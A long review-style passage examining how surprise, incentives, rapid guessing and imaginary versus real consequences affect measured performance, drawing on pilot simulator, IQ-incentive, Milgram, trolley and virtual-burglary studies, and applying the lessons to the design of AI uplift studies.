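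The distraction makes the result harder to interpret. Pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond to the unexpected stall and 2.0 seconds to respond to the expected one, but Landman and colleagues acknowledge that some of that delay must have come from looking away from the instruments. The distraction may also have made the pilots' first movements hastier. Many pilots failed some of the criteria even when they expected the stall, so better-trained pilots might be less affected by surprise.

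Still, these pilots had practised stalls in the same simulator earlier in the session, and they knew throughout that they could not crash. A pilot on a routine flight who hasn't thought about stalls for months would probably find one more surprising. One participant said he came out of "performance mode" because he believed a new phase of the experiment had begun. This resembles the difference between maximum and typical performance, but the pilots still knew they were in an experiment and had only stopped expecting a test of their stall recovery.

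### Remedies

Varying what happens and when is the obvious remedy for anticipation. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a later experiment in which Landman and her colleagues taught 20 airline pilots some manoeuvres in an unfamiliar aircraft. Pilots whose training was less predictable used the throttle and airspeed more effectively in a surprise test. The groups did not differ significantly in the ordinary control tests, so a predictable examination would not have shown the benefit. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was small and the surprise test was also in a simulator.

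Surprise is harder to use in examinations than in training. Candidates who face different emergencies at different times haven't taken quite the same test, and they tell their colleagues afterwards what happened. The 2017 experiment excluded pilots who had taken part in similar ones. Examiners could run some sessions in which nothing goes wrong, so that candidates can't earn marks just by waiting for trouble, as the ambulance crews in the Swedish simulation did. But simulator time is expensive, and most airlines would see a session without an emergency as wasteful.

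Process criteria can reveal differences in performance that outcome criteria miss. In the stall experiment, pilots lost an average of 1,508 feet when they expected the stall and 1,693 feet when they did not, and all of them recovered without a dramatic loss of altitude. An examiner with a limit of 2,000 feet might have noticed little difference, even though the number who began the recovery correctly fell from 16 to 6 when the stall was unexpected. The experiment supports using process criteria to measure performance, but it didn't test whether pilots trained under them recover better in flight.

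Candidates can still memorise a list of correct steps, as the medical checklists show. Medical educators often use global ratings instead for this reason, and there is good evidence that experienced physicians' ratings are about as reliable as checklists. Hodges and colleagues give some reason to think these ratings also measure expertise better, at least in some kinds of interview. But a candidate who can't prepare for a list may instead learn to look confident, and an examiner might reward that. The FAA's criteria are a reasonable compromise, because they specify what the pilot has to do but leave the examiner to judge whether he did it promptly and made good use of his height and speed.

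The case for hiding the criteria from candidates is weaker, because none of these experiments tested it separately and candidates can still guess. Examiners should be much more cautious about hiding how the simulator works. The pilots at American Airlines didn't know their controls were disabled, so they had no way to discount what they saw. The FAA now asks instructors to tell pilots about a simulator's limitations.

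After the crash, American Airlines stopped presenting the exercise as a take-off behind a heavy jet. Instructors now put the aircraft into an unusual attitude, freeze the simulator while they discuss it with the pilot, and then hand over the controls. This removes the false cause and the false delay, but the pilot also gets no practice in noticing the upset as it begins. The NTSB suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be safer for some of this training because they are less likely to teach pilots something untrue about the aircraft.

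## Incentive experiments and response times: how hard people try when little is at stake

A pilot who fails a regular simulator check may lose the right to fly, so his examiner can usually assume that he is trying. A volunteer in a research study loses very little by doing badly. If she gets half the questions wrong, researchers can't tell from her score alone whether she didn't know the answers or stopped caring partway through.

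Psychologists often explain effort with expectancy-value theory, in which motivation is the value a person places on success multiplied by how likely she thinks it is. Because the two multiply, she has little reason to try if she is sure she will fail or if the result means nothing to her. When a test has no consequences, the value of doing well has to come from curiosity, pride or a wish to oblige the researcher. People differ in these, so a low-stakes test measures willingness as well as ability. The differences in willingness are construct-irrelevant variance, meaning variation in scores caused by something the test isn't meant to measure.

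### Paying students on the day of the test

Researchers can find out how much willingness to try matters by paying a random half of the examinees for good answers and announcing the payment too late for anyone to study. Gneezy, List and colleagues did this in two American and four Shanghai high schools (*Measuring Success in Education*, 2019). The students had 25 minutes for 25 mathematics questions from PISA, an international survey that tests 15-year-olds. Shanghai had ranked first in PISA mathematics in 2012, and the United States 36th.

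Just before the test, each American student in the paid group received an envelope with 25 one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose one for every question they got wrong or left blank. Paid students in Shanghai were offered similar terms in yuan.

A working paper by Gneezy and colleagues (2017) covers 447 American students and 280 from three schools in Shanghai. The money raised American scores by about 1.4 to 1.6 questions, or a little over a fifth of a standard deviation. In Shanghai the estimated gain was about 0.2 questions and was not statistically significant.

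Wrong answers carried no penalty for the unpaid students, so anyone who cared about their score should have answered every question. Unpaid Americans left many questions blank in the second half of the test. Payment raised the share they attempted in that half by about 10 percentage points. It also raised accuracy on attempted questions by about 4 percentage points, so the paid students weren't simply guessing more.

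The weakest students tried harder for the money too, but their scores hardly changed, presumably because they didn't know the material. Students with predicted scores near the national average gained the most. A low-stakes test therefore seems to underrate capable but unmotivated people more than people who can't do the work.

Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same extra effort on the real PISA would have moved the United States from 36th place to 19th. Two schools, one of them a private boarding school, are weak evidence for that estimate, as they partly acknowledge. The Shanghai result is also ambiguous, because students there may already have been doing their best, or the money may have mattered less to them. Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues (2024) give some support to the second explanation in *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD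 cultures* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). If money works less well in Shanghai, researchers can't measure how much effort students there were holding back by paying them.

### A fabricated study and the evidence on IQ

For more than a decade, the standard evidence on incentives and intelligence tests was a 2011 meta-analysis by Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*. It pooled 46 samples with 2,008 people and found that material rewards raised IQ scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 points. The effect was 0.94 standard deviations in samples with below-average IQs and 0.26 in the others. Large rewards seemed to raise scores much more than small ones.

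One of the pooled studies, from 1978, reported big gains among students in special education classes who were offered records, sports tickets and portable radios. In 1987, the US National Institute of Mental Health found that its lead author, the psychologist Stephen Breuning, had fabricated results in ten other articles. The journal retracted the 1978 study in December 2024. According to *More than three decades after misconduct ruling* (2025), a report by the news site Retraction Watch, Breuning's co-author agreed that the study had probably never taken place.

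Duckworth and her co-authors then retracted their paper, as Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) describes. Without Breuning's data, the average effect was smaller but still significant. However, all four of their tests now gave strong evidence of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. According to the retraction notice, cited in Warne's *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (2025), the effect fell from 0.64 to 0.47, and then to 0.16 after correction for publication bias. The corrected effect is about 2.4 IQ points, and its confidence interval included zero. Breuning's supposed students were in special education, so his data may also have exaggerated the difference between low and high scorers.

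Warne, whose complaints led to the retractions, prefers three newer studies by Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac (2022). Bates and Gignac paid adults for better scores online and found a gain of about 2.5 IQ points, with no sign that larger payments worked better. Warne works for a company that sells an online IQ test, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But the newer studies look stronger, because Bates and Gignac registered their plans in advance and their combined sample was nearly as large as that of all the studies left in the meta-analysis.

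Bates (2025), in *Is trying harder enough*, concluded that effort has no effect on cognitive scores. In one experiment, 500 adults took a ten-item test of imagining folded paper, and a random half were then offered £2 if they improved on a second version. The offer raised the effort people said they would make but had no detectable effect on their scores. An experiment with 1,237 people gave a similar result. *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort*, an earlier experiment with 99 adults, also found that money increased reported effort without significantly changing scores.

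Bates treated a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, the same mistake researchers make when they call a driving simulator valid because they found no significant difference from the road. In his larger experiment, the estimated effect of one standard deviation of effort was 0.27 standard deviations of score, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.62. That interval includes zero, but also effects that would matter a great deal. *Effort Matters*, a reply to Bates, makes this objection and finds a significant effect after pooling his data with data from 2022, though the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

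A bonus changes effort only a little, so its effect on scores is hard to detect. If a bonus raises effort by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of effort raises the score by 0.3 standard deviations, then the bonus raises scores by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations, or less than one IQ point. Researchers would need thousands of people to detect that difference. *Effort Matters* gives a figure of about 6,500 for a moderate effect.

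Payment may also affect some tests more than others. People have little time to lose interest in a few puzzles with a three-minute limit, and trying harder won't help someone who can't picture the folded paper. The American students gained most in the second half of a longer test, where many of them would otherwise have stopped answering. Bates accepts that effort matters when a task depends on persistence over time. An uplift study that lasts for days or weeks is more like the longer test, so his results offer little reassurance about it.

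In *Gender, confidence, and the mismeasure of intelligence, competitiveness, and literacy*, Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026) paid people to report truthfully how confident they were in each answer, and found that the payments affected measured intelligence, particularly for women. This doesn't contradict Bates, because the payments rewarded honesty about confidence, but it is another reason not to assume that paid and unpaid tests measure the same thing.

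### Counting rapid guesses

Researchers can't run an incentive experiment every time they give a test. A cheaper method, which Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong introduced in 2005, uses the time people spend on each question. If someone answers a paragraph-long question in two seconds, she can't have read it. This is rapid guessing, and response-time effort is the share of items on which a person took long enough to avoid the label:

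Response-time effort = items answered at or above the time threshold ÷ all items

Suppose a woman answers six items on a 40-item test faster than the threshold. Her response-time effort is 34/40 = 0.85. Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values*, use a common rule that counts people as engaged only if they score above 0.90. To meet it, she would have needed at least 37 slow answers, since 36 would put her exactly at 0.90.

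The simplest response-time threshold is the same for every item. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), an online survey that gave students credit just for taking part, set it at five seconds. But five seconds is ample time for a short question and far too little for a page of text.

Researchers can plot the response times for each item to find a threshold that separates guesses from real attempts. If some people guess and others work, the plot often has two humps, and researchers set the threshold at the dip between them. *Question Type, Cognitive Load, and CEFR Alignment* (2026) found the dip at 1.04 seconds for multiple-choice questions in a language-learning app, and removed 5,662 answers given faster than that. Some items have no clear dip, especially if people can solve them quickly. Researchers can also look for the time below which answers are no more accurate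 than chance.

None of these methods classifies every answer correctly, because some people answer quickly in earnest and others guess slowly. Welling and colleagues simulated tests in which they knew which answers were guesses. A five-second threshold caught at least 72% of the guesses, and a separate threshold for each type of item caught at least 89%. Both correctly passed more than 98% of the genuine answers. Real data are harder to classify, and *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which several methods misclassified between 8% and 16% of answers. In the paper's own simulations, the methods tended to miss guesses more than to flag real attempts, so response-time effort probably somewhat overstates how hard people tried.

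Once researchers have flagged the guesses, they have to decide how to score them. The effort-moderated model, from *An Application of Item Response Time* (2006), gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = φ × P(correct if trying) + (1 − φ) × chance

where φ is 1 for an answer slower than the threshold and 0 for a rapid guess. The probability for someone who is trying rises with ability, but chance is the same for everyone, say 0.25 with four options. A rapid guess therefore carries no information about ability, and the model treats it as missing.

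Suppose the woman with six rapid guesses gets 70% of items right when she tries. She can expect 23.8 correct answers from the 34 items she worked on and 1.5 from the six guesses, or 25.3 out of 40 (63%). If the researchers leave out the guesses, she scores 23.8 out of 34, which is 70%. The full model also allows for the difficulty of each item. But leaving out the guesses assumes that they came at random points in the test. If she guessed on those six items because she saw at once that she couldn't answer them, she would have got few of them right anyway, and leaving them out makes her score too high.

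Correcting for rapid guessing can change comparisons between groups. Welling and colleagues report that rapid-guessing rates in large assessments range from under 1% to nearly 20%. They also describe an analysis of PISA in which boys guessed rapidly more often than girls of the same ability. Correcting for this shifted the gender gap in boys' favour by up to 0.36 standard deviations in mathematics and up to 0.40 in science. These shifts are larger than the effect of paying American students.

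In their own data, from 478 current or former German university students who took a reading test online without supervision, the correction mattered much less. About 3% of answers were rapid guesses. The gap between students of medicine or arts and students of sports or engineering was 0.66 standard deviations without a correction and as little as 0.59 with one. Rapid guessing became more common as the test went on, rising from 0.2% of answers to the first item to about 5% of answers to the last. But 130 of the 478 gave no valid answer to the last item, and researchers can't tell from response times whether those people gave up or ran out of time.

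### What questionnaires and attention checks miss

Many researchers use the easier method of asking people how hard they tried. Bates had 393 adults say how hard they would try, spend 90 seconds judging whether simple sentences were true, and then say how hard they had tried. The effort people reported afterwards correlated .24 with their scores, but the effort they predicted beforehand correlated only .03.

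Bates thinks that people who did well concluded that they must have tried. This is plausible, since someone who has just struggled may prefer to say that she wasn't trying. But people may also be bad at predicting their own effort, in which case the later reports are partly correct and the earlier ones mostly reflect what people intended. Either way, a questionnaire at the end of a long test gives one rating for the whole session, so it can't show that someone worked hard for an hour and then coasted.

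Trained observers may have a similar problem. In the part of their paper that needed no correction, Duckworth and colleagues had observers watch 15 minutes of video of each of 251 boys taking an IQ test and rate his motivation. Boys rated as more motivated had higher scores and did better in later life. But a boy who keeps getting answers right probably looks more motivated than one who is stuck, so the ratings may partly reflect how well the boys were doing on the test.

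Attention checks are simple questions that anyone who has read the instructions should get right. They catch people who skip the instructions and some who click at random, but only at the moment of the check. In Bates's experiment with 500 people, everyone correctly identified the bonus on offer. This showed that they knew about the money, as the experiment required, but it didn't measure how hard they then worked on the puzzles.

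Software can record response times for every item without interrupting anyone or relying on their honesty. Response times are good for identifying people who rush and showing when they started rushing, but they miss people who are slow and not trying. A student who looks at a question for 40 seconds while thinking about something else counts as engaged, and so does one who leaves the page to answer a message, a problem that *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* acknowledges. Holopainen and colleagues also mention partial engagement, in which someone reads the question but doesn't think about it enough. A lot of low effort is probably like this, and no response-time threshold will detect it.

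Fast answers don't always mean low motivation. People may guess quickly because time is running out, or because they can see at a glance that a question is too hard for them. Even a perfect count of rapid guesses wouldn't show why they guessed.

### Excluding people who didn't try

Researchers often drop people who made little effort. *Myths and realities*, a review of questionnaires and tests with low stakes, calls this motivation filtering and cites several studies that support it. Filtering makes sense in a survey of what students know, but in a randomised trial it can make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none, because the treatment may change who tries.

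An AI assistant could easily do that, because it might make a hard task seem possible, and people would then try harder, according to expectancy-value theory. Suppose an uplift study has 100 volunteers in each group, and AI makes no difference to anyone's score. Half of each group are strong volunteers who score 60, and half are weak ones who score 20 whether they persist or not. In the internet-only group, 30 of the weak volunteers get discouraged and stop trying, while the assistant keeps everyone in the AI group going.

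| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong volunteers, scoring 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Weak volunteers who persist, scoring 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Weak volunteers who stop trying, scoring 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Average score of everyone | 40 | 40 |
| Average after excluding those who stopped | 48.6 | 40 |

The full comparison correctly shows no effect. After the exclusions, AI seems to lower scores by 8.6 points, because the researchers have removed weak volunteers from only the control group. If instead 30 weak volunteers in the AI group paste in whatever the model writes, and researchers exclude them because a time threshold flags them as not trying, the same calculation makes AI seem to raise scores by 8.6 points.

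The obvious remedy is to compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, including the people who gave up. Researchers can still exclude people for low effort on a practice task if the task comes before random assignment, when the treatment can't yet have affected anyone.

Removing individual guesses is safer than removing people, at least on multiple-choice tests. In simulations by Welling and colleagues, treating rapid guesses as missing kept the error in the estimated difference between groups to at most 0.03 standard deviations, even when one group guessed more than the other. Leaving the guesses in produced errors of up to 0.15. But the simulated people did not choose to guess on the questions they couldn't answer. If an AI system changes which questions people skip, the correction could introduce a bias.

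Another reason to keep the people who gave up is that the assistant may affect who gives up. If beginners with only a search engine lose heart and beginners with an assistant carry on, the assistant has helped them, and that help is part of its effect on volunteers. A determined attacker might not have lost heart with only a search engine, so the effect could be much smaller for them. Excluding the discouraged volunteers doesn't estimate that smaller effect, because the remaining groups are no longer comparable through random assignment.

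### Tasks that last for hours or weeks

Wise and Gao (2017), in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests*, point out that response-time effort suits questions where people must select an answer before moving on. The measure can fail after even a small change of format. In the language app, thousands of multiple-choice answers were faster than the threshold, but only three answers took less than a second when learners had to drag words into place or fill in a gap. Learners may have been just as bored with those formats, but they couldn't finish them with one click.

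Growing cells or drafting a plan is even less like answering a multiple-choice question. Nobody completes such a task in two seconds, so there is no cluster of obvious guesses that researchers could use to set a time threshold. Long gaps are just as hard to interpret, because a volunteer who does nothing for 40 minutes may have given up or may be waiting for an incubator. When volunteers use AI, fast work is ambiguous too, because someone who produces a protocol in a minute may have stopped thinking or may be using the assistant exactly as an attacker would.

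Researchers who study longer problem-solving use broader measures. *Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving* (2026) lists time on task, number of actions and completion rates among the usual measures, and treats them as signs of engagement without claiming to measure motivation. It also adjusts students' typical response times for the difficulty and context of each problem. This matters because a slow answer to a hard problem is normal. An uplift study has far fewer repeated tasks from which to estimate such adjustments, and each participant may take a different route.

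Researchers may still be able to use the idea behind response-time effort by looking for moments when a person who was trying would clearly have done something. For example, they could ask whether a volunteer repeated a failed experiment while she still had time and materials, read the model's answer before following it, or skipped a check that she had done earlier. They can answer some of these questions from records of keystrokes and laboratory work. Comparing the answers over time would be most informative, because a volunteer who repeated every failed step in her first week and none in her sixth has probably lost interest, however many hours she spent in the laboratory.

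Some uplift studies pay bonuses for results, which may keep effort up but may not improve everyone's results. Among the American students, the money got nearly everyone to attempt more questions but raised scores only for those who could answer them. In a laboratory, a bonus might likewise persuade a beginner to try a failed procedure five more times without helping her see what went wrong.

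## Experiments comparing hypothetical, simulated and real consequences

Real money can change what people choose as well as how hard they try. People in a simulator, like people answering a hypothetical question, choose between outcomes that won't happen. To find out how much this matters, some researchers have offered people the same choice with real and with imaginary consequences. Others have staged a consequence that looked real, then asked participants how strongly they believed it was real.

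### Gambling with real and imaginary money

Economists can compare hypothetical and real consequences quite cleanly because they can pay people. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave people ten choices between two lotteries. The safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. Each lottery had a 10% chance of paying its higher prize in the first choice, and this chance rose by 10 percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the tenth. Participants knew that the researchers would pick one of the ten choices at random and pay out the result.

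Someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the safe lottery four times and then switch. In the fifth choice, the safe lottery pays $1.80 on average and the risky one about $1.98. People who take the safe lottery more than four times are avoiding risk, and the number of safe choices measures how strongly they avoid it.

The participants, students and some faculty at three American universities, made 5.2 safe choices on average. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. At the largest scale, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. The table gives the average number of safe choices.

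| Size of prizes | Imaginary money | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times the original | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Larger prizes made people much more cautious, but only when the money was real. Six of the 18 people who played for the largest real prizes refused any chance of ending up with $9. Of the 93 people who made choices for both real and imaginary prizes at 20 times the original size, 44 were more cautious with real money and seven were less so.

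One weakness was that people always faced the small prizes before the large real ones, so practice might have made them more cautious. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested this on 178 students with prizes ten times the original. On an index where 0 means indifference to risk, students scored 0.37 with the small prizes and 0.74 with the large prizes that followed, but students who saw only the large prizes scored 0.57. The size of the prizes explained a little over half of the apparent increase in caution.

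In a reply under the same title, Holt and Laury reported a new experiment in which 168 students each saw only one version. Multiplying the prizes by 20 raised the number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money, and from 5.6 to 5.7 with imaginary money, so the main finding held. According to Barreda (2011), a 1999 review of 74 experiments concluded that people say they would take more risk than they actually take when paid, but Barreda reports a contrary result.

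When lottery prizes were small, people made almost the same choices with real and imaginary money, so they probably weren't answering the imaginary questions carelessly. They seem to have treated an imaginary $77 much like a real $3.85. A pilot might likewise treat a simulated crash as a minor setback. But nobody could lose money in these lotteries, so they are only indirect evidence about how people treat imaginary losses.

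### Paying to spare a stranger pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge, England, £20 each and told them that a stranger in a nearby room was due to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, pressing a button multiplied the remaining money by a random number up to 10, so participants could win up to £200.

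The stranger was working with the researchers and received no shocks during the session. To make the story convincing, the researchers introduced the two people to each other and gave the participant a mild shock from the machine. After each decision, the participant watched what looked like live video of the stranger's hand reacting. The researchers had recorded the video beforehand, using real shocks.

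Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% said they would keep any money. The people who thought the shocks were real kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% wrongly predicted that participants would keep less money if the shocks were real.

The result depends on whether participants believed the shocks were real, since anyone who doubted them had little reason to pay. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who expressed serious doubts. The 15 who believed most firmly kept £11.75, still far more than the readers said they would keep. The researchers also argue that a selfish participant who had seen through the story would want to say so, to avoid looking cruel.

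A bigger problem is that the two groups answered different questions. The readers had to say whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it and let the stranger be shocked. The people in the laboratory could compromise, and paid an average of about 37p a shock. Some of the readers might have compromised too if the question had encouraged it.

A second study supports this suspicion. FeldmanHall and colleagues ran three more imaginary versions, each closer to the real one. In the closest, 15 people met the stranger, felt the sample shock and made all 20 decisions at the computer, but they knew that the money and shocks were imaginary, and they saw a blank screen instead of the video. The amount they kept did not differ significantly from that in the real version. With groups this small, the true difference could easily be £3 either way, but that is much less than the original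 gap of £11.

This is encouraging for simulations, because it suggests much of the gap came from asking people to imagine the whole task at once, whereas a simulator takes them through it step by step, as the closest version did. However, the study can't show which imaginary consequence mattered more, because the researchers always made the money and the shocks either both real or both imaginary.

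### Shocking one mouse to spare five

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version with mice. Students at Ghent University entered a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine delivered no shocks.

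Of the 83 students who only read about this situation, 34% said they would leave the five mice to be shocked. Among the 192 who faced the cages, 16% did. So people were more willing to harm one animal to spare five when the harm seemed real. Those who pressed the button often seemed apologetic afterwards, according to Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018). Bostyn explained that people answering a hypothetical question can pick the most socially acceptable option because they don't have to live with the result.

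On average, the students were 55% sure that no shock would come, and 12 were completely sure. Bostyn and colleagues found the same pattern when they accounted for these doubts. The students also rated their discomfort at 5.3 out of 7, which is high for people who thought the shock probably wouldn't happen.

The researchers filled the laboratory group first and gave the written version to the remaining students, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Students in the laboratory also had a running clock and an experimenter in the room. People may feel differently about hurting one mouse than about hurting one person.

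Bostyn and colleagues concluded more broadly that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting what people do. All the students had answered ten written dilemmas beforehand. Those who approved more of sacrificing one person to save several were more likely to say they would press the button in the written mouse dilemma, with an odds ratio of 2.14. For actually pressing the button in the laboratory, the odds ratio was 1.35 and not statistically significant. Bialek (2019), a commentary on the experiment, disputes that such dilemmas reveal little about real choices.

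The published figures somewhat support that objection. The odds ratios of 2.14 and 1.35 come from separate groups, and a rough calculation shows that they don't differ significantly (z is about 0.9). Written answers may therefore predict behaviour about equally well in both cases. But the researchers' further analysis of the laboratory group favoured the absence of any relationship, so the question remains open.

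### What Milgram's participants believed

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one version, 65% of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite his screams. Milgram treated this as evidence of how readily people obey authority, but that interpretation depends on the participants having believed they were hurting someone.

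Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. Murata had compared how far participants believed the shocks were real with how strong a shock they gave. In 18 of the 23 variations of Milgram's experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who did not. If belief made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

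*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) describes an analysis of 656 questionnaires that participants filled in after the experiment. Perry told Dolan that participants who believed the man they were told to shock was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. Across all variations of the experiment, 56% of participants refused to continue at some point.

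Participants' claims of disbelief are hard to interpret because they came after the experiment. A man who has just pressed the 450-volt switch has a strong motive to say that he never believed the shocks were real. Interviews recorded immediately after the sessions have the same weakness. The Psychologist describes an analysis of 91 of these interviews by Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz, in which most participants were sceptical that anyone had been seriously harmed.

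Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, reject disbelief as a general explanation because, they argue, it can't easily account for what people did in Milgram's experiments and the many replications, and it fits poorly with what participants said about their experience. They may be right that most participants were not simply playing along, but moderate doubt could still have kept some people going who would otherwise have stopped. Milgram's 65% would then overestimate how many people obey when they are certain they are doing harm.

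### Shocking a virtual woman

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, removed the uncertainty about whether participants believed the shocks were real by telling them all that they were not. The 34 participants gave memory tests and simulated shocks to an obviously computer-generated woman. Twenty-three could see and hear her, and she protested increasingly as the voltage rose. The other 11 saw her briefly at the start and then received her answers only as text, without protests.

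The average heart rate of participants who could see and hear her rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 74 early in the test and 78 near the end. The text group's average also rose at first, but then fell almost to its resting level. Skin conductance, which increases with arousal, was higher in the group that could see and hear her.

Their behaviour also changed. Near the end, the woman stopped answering, which the rules counted as a mistake. People who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before calling the answer wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question out again, which nobody in the text group did. Two participants admitted they had stressed the correct answers to help her.

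Still, 17 of the 23 gave all 20 shocks. Six stopped early, three of them just one shock before the end. All 11 people in the text group finished. The researchers had left out a participant who stopped after five shocks, so the true rate of refusal was slightly higher. Some who carried on said they could do so only by continually reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening.

Slater and colleagues concluded that people tend to respond to such a situation as if it were real. Their evidence is better for stress than for decisions. The six refusals are not comparable with Milgram's results, because the virtual woman protested less violently than his actor and the experimenter kept reminding people that they could stop. People may also have stopped because the experience was unpleasant, as they might walk out of a distressing film, rather than because they felt it was wrong to go on.

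### Trusting the experimenter with a snake

Participants can also conclude that an act is harmless even when everything they see and hear suggests it is harmful. Two earlier researchers had claimed that hypnosis could make people do dangerous things, because hypnotised people would reach for a venomous snake or throw acid at someone. Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, suspected that people would do the same without hypnosis if an experimenter asked them to.

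Researchers at the University of Sydney asked participants to pick up one of Australia's most venomous snakes, to take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with their bare hand, and to throw the acid in an assistant's face. Participants did not know that an invisible sheet of glass protected them from the snake, or that the experimenter swapped the acid for a harmless coloured liquid before they threw it. The acid around the coin was real, but participants washed their hand immediately.

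Five of the six hypnotised people attempted all three acts, as did all six people who were pretending to be hypnotised. The experimenter giving the instructions did not know who was pretending. Another six people were neither hypnotised nor pretending, but the experimenter's manner made it clear he expected them to comply. Five of them attempted both acts with acid, though two of the five refused to touch the snake.

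The experimenter's expectations seemed to matter a lot. When he hinted to a different group of six that he expected them to refuse, three reached for the snake, but only one attempted either acid task. Orne and Evans also tried the tasks on fellow academics outside any formal experiment, and all refused to take the coin out of the acid.

Almost everyone who attempted the acts said later that they had felt safe, because responsible experimenters wouldn't let anyone get hurt. Some thought the snake had no venom or fangs. Others thought the assistant could duck, and one suspected that the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. The groups were tiny, and people may have made up these explanations afterwards to justify what they had done. But the academics' refusals make it unlikely that the participants were simply unafraid of snakes and acid.

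Orne and Evans concluded that it might be impossible to test hypnosis this way, because people assume that anything an experimenter requests is acceptable. The same doubt applies to any study that uses volunteers' willingness to do something dangerous as evidence of what they would do alone, even if the researchers never mention safety.

### Why choices shift in different directions

People probably give less weight to imaginary consequences and more to whatever is still real. In the lotteries, people took more risks because the safe prize they passed up was imaginary. Orne and Evans's participants likewise did things that would have been reckless if they had expected to be hurt. People who only read about the stranger and the £20 had nothing to gain by being selfish, so they could choose to be generous without giving anything up. The victim's pain mattered less to those of Milgram's participants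 who doubted the shocks, but the experimenter was still there telling them to continue.

The mouse experiment fits this account less well, because both options involved pain to an animal. Perhaps students who only read about the choice cared more about not seeming like someone who would shock a mouse, but the opposite result would have been almost as easy to explain. FeldmanHall's imaginary version closest to the real one is a more serious problem for the account, because people kept a lot of imaginary money. They may have accepted a fiction contract and acted as they thought they would with real money. People who read only a few sentences had less help in doing this.

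Feelings seem to depend less on whether the consequences are real. Slater's participants became stressed over a woman they knew was artificial, and the Ghent students felt uneasy about shocks they mostly doubted were real. Brain scans in *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions* (2012) showed that real and hypothetical decisions both engaged a network associated with concern for others, but real decisions also engaged the amygdala and anterior cingulate, areas involved in emotional and social responses.

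A volunteer in an uplift study has neither an attacker's reward nor the dangers an attacker faces. She gains nothing from a weapon, so she may give up sooner than an attacker would. A bonus for finishing would give her a reason to persist, but her work still wouldn't endanger her or anyone else.

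## Mock burglaries by offenders and students in real and virtual houses

Researchers who simulate a harmful act usually have to test people who have never committed it. Burglary is an exception, because prisons hold many experienced burglars and some are willing to demonstrate how they work. The psychologists Claire Nee and Jean-Louis van Gelder lead the Virtual Burglary Project, in which offenders and law-abiding people explore or burgle computer-generated houses. The project collects data in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom, according to the *Virtual Burglary Project* page of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law. Its experiments give some idea of how well an ordinary volunteer can stand in for an offender.

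### One house in brick and on a laptop

*New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments* (Nee, White and colleagues, 2015) was the project's forerunner. The researchers recruited six men who had each committed several hundred burglaries and six male postgraduates with no history of offending. Householders were reluctant to let former burglars in, so the researchers used a two-storey house where police normally interviewed people, and put laptops, wallets and phones in it. They also built a simple virtual copy of the house on a laptop, with everything in the same place.

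Each man burgled both the real house and its virtual copy. Half of each group started with the real house and half with the copy, and nobody knew about the second burglary until he had finished the first. In the real house, participants wore a head-mounted camera and touched the things they would have taken. In the virtual house, they used a laptop and clicked on items, which then disappeared. The table gives medians in every row except the first.

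| | Burglars, real house | Students, real house | Burglars, laptop | Students, laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered at the rear | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Time spent in high-value areas | 58% | 20% | 44% | 37% |
| Items taken | 28.5 | 34 | 39 | 34 |
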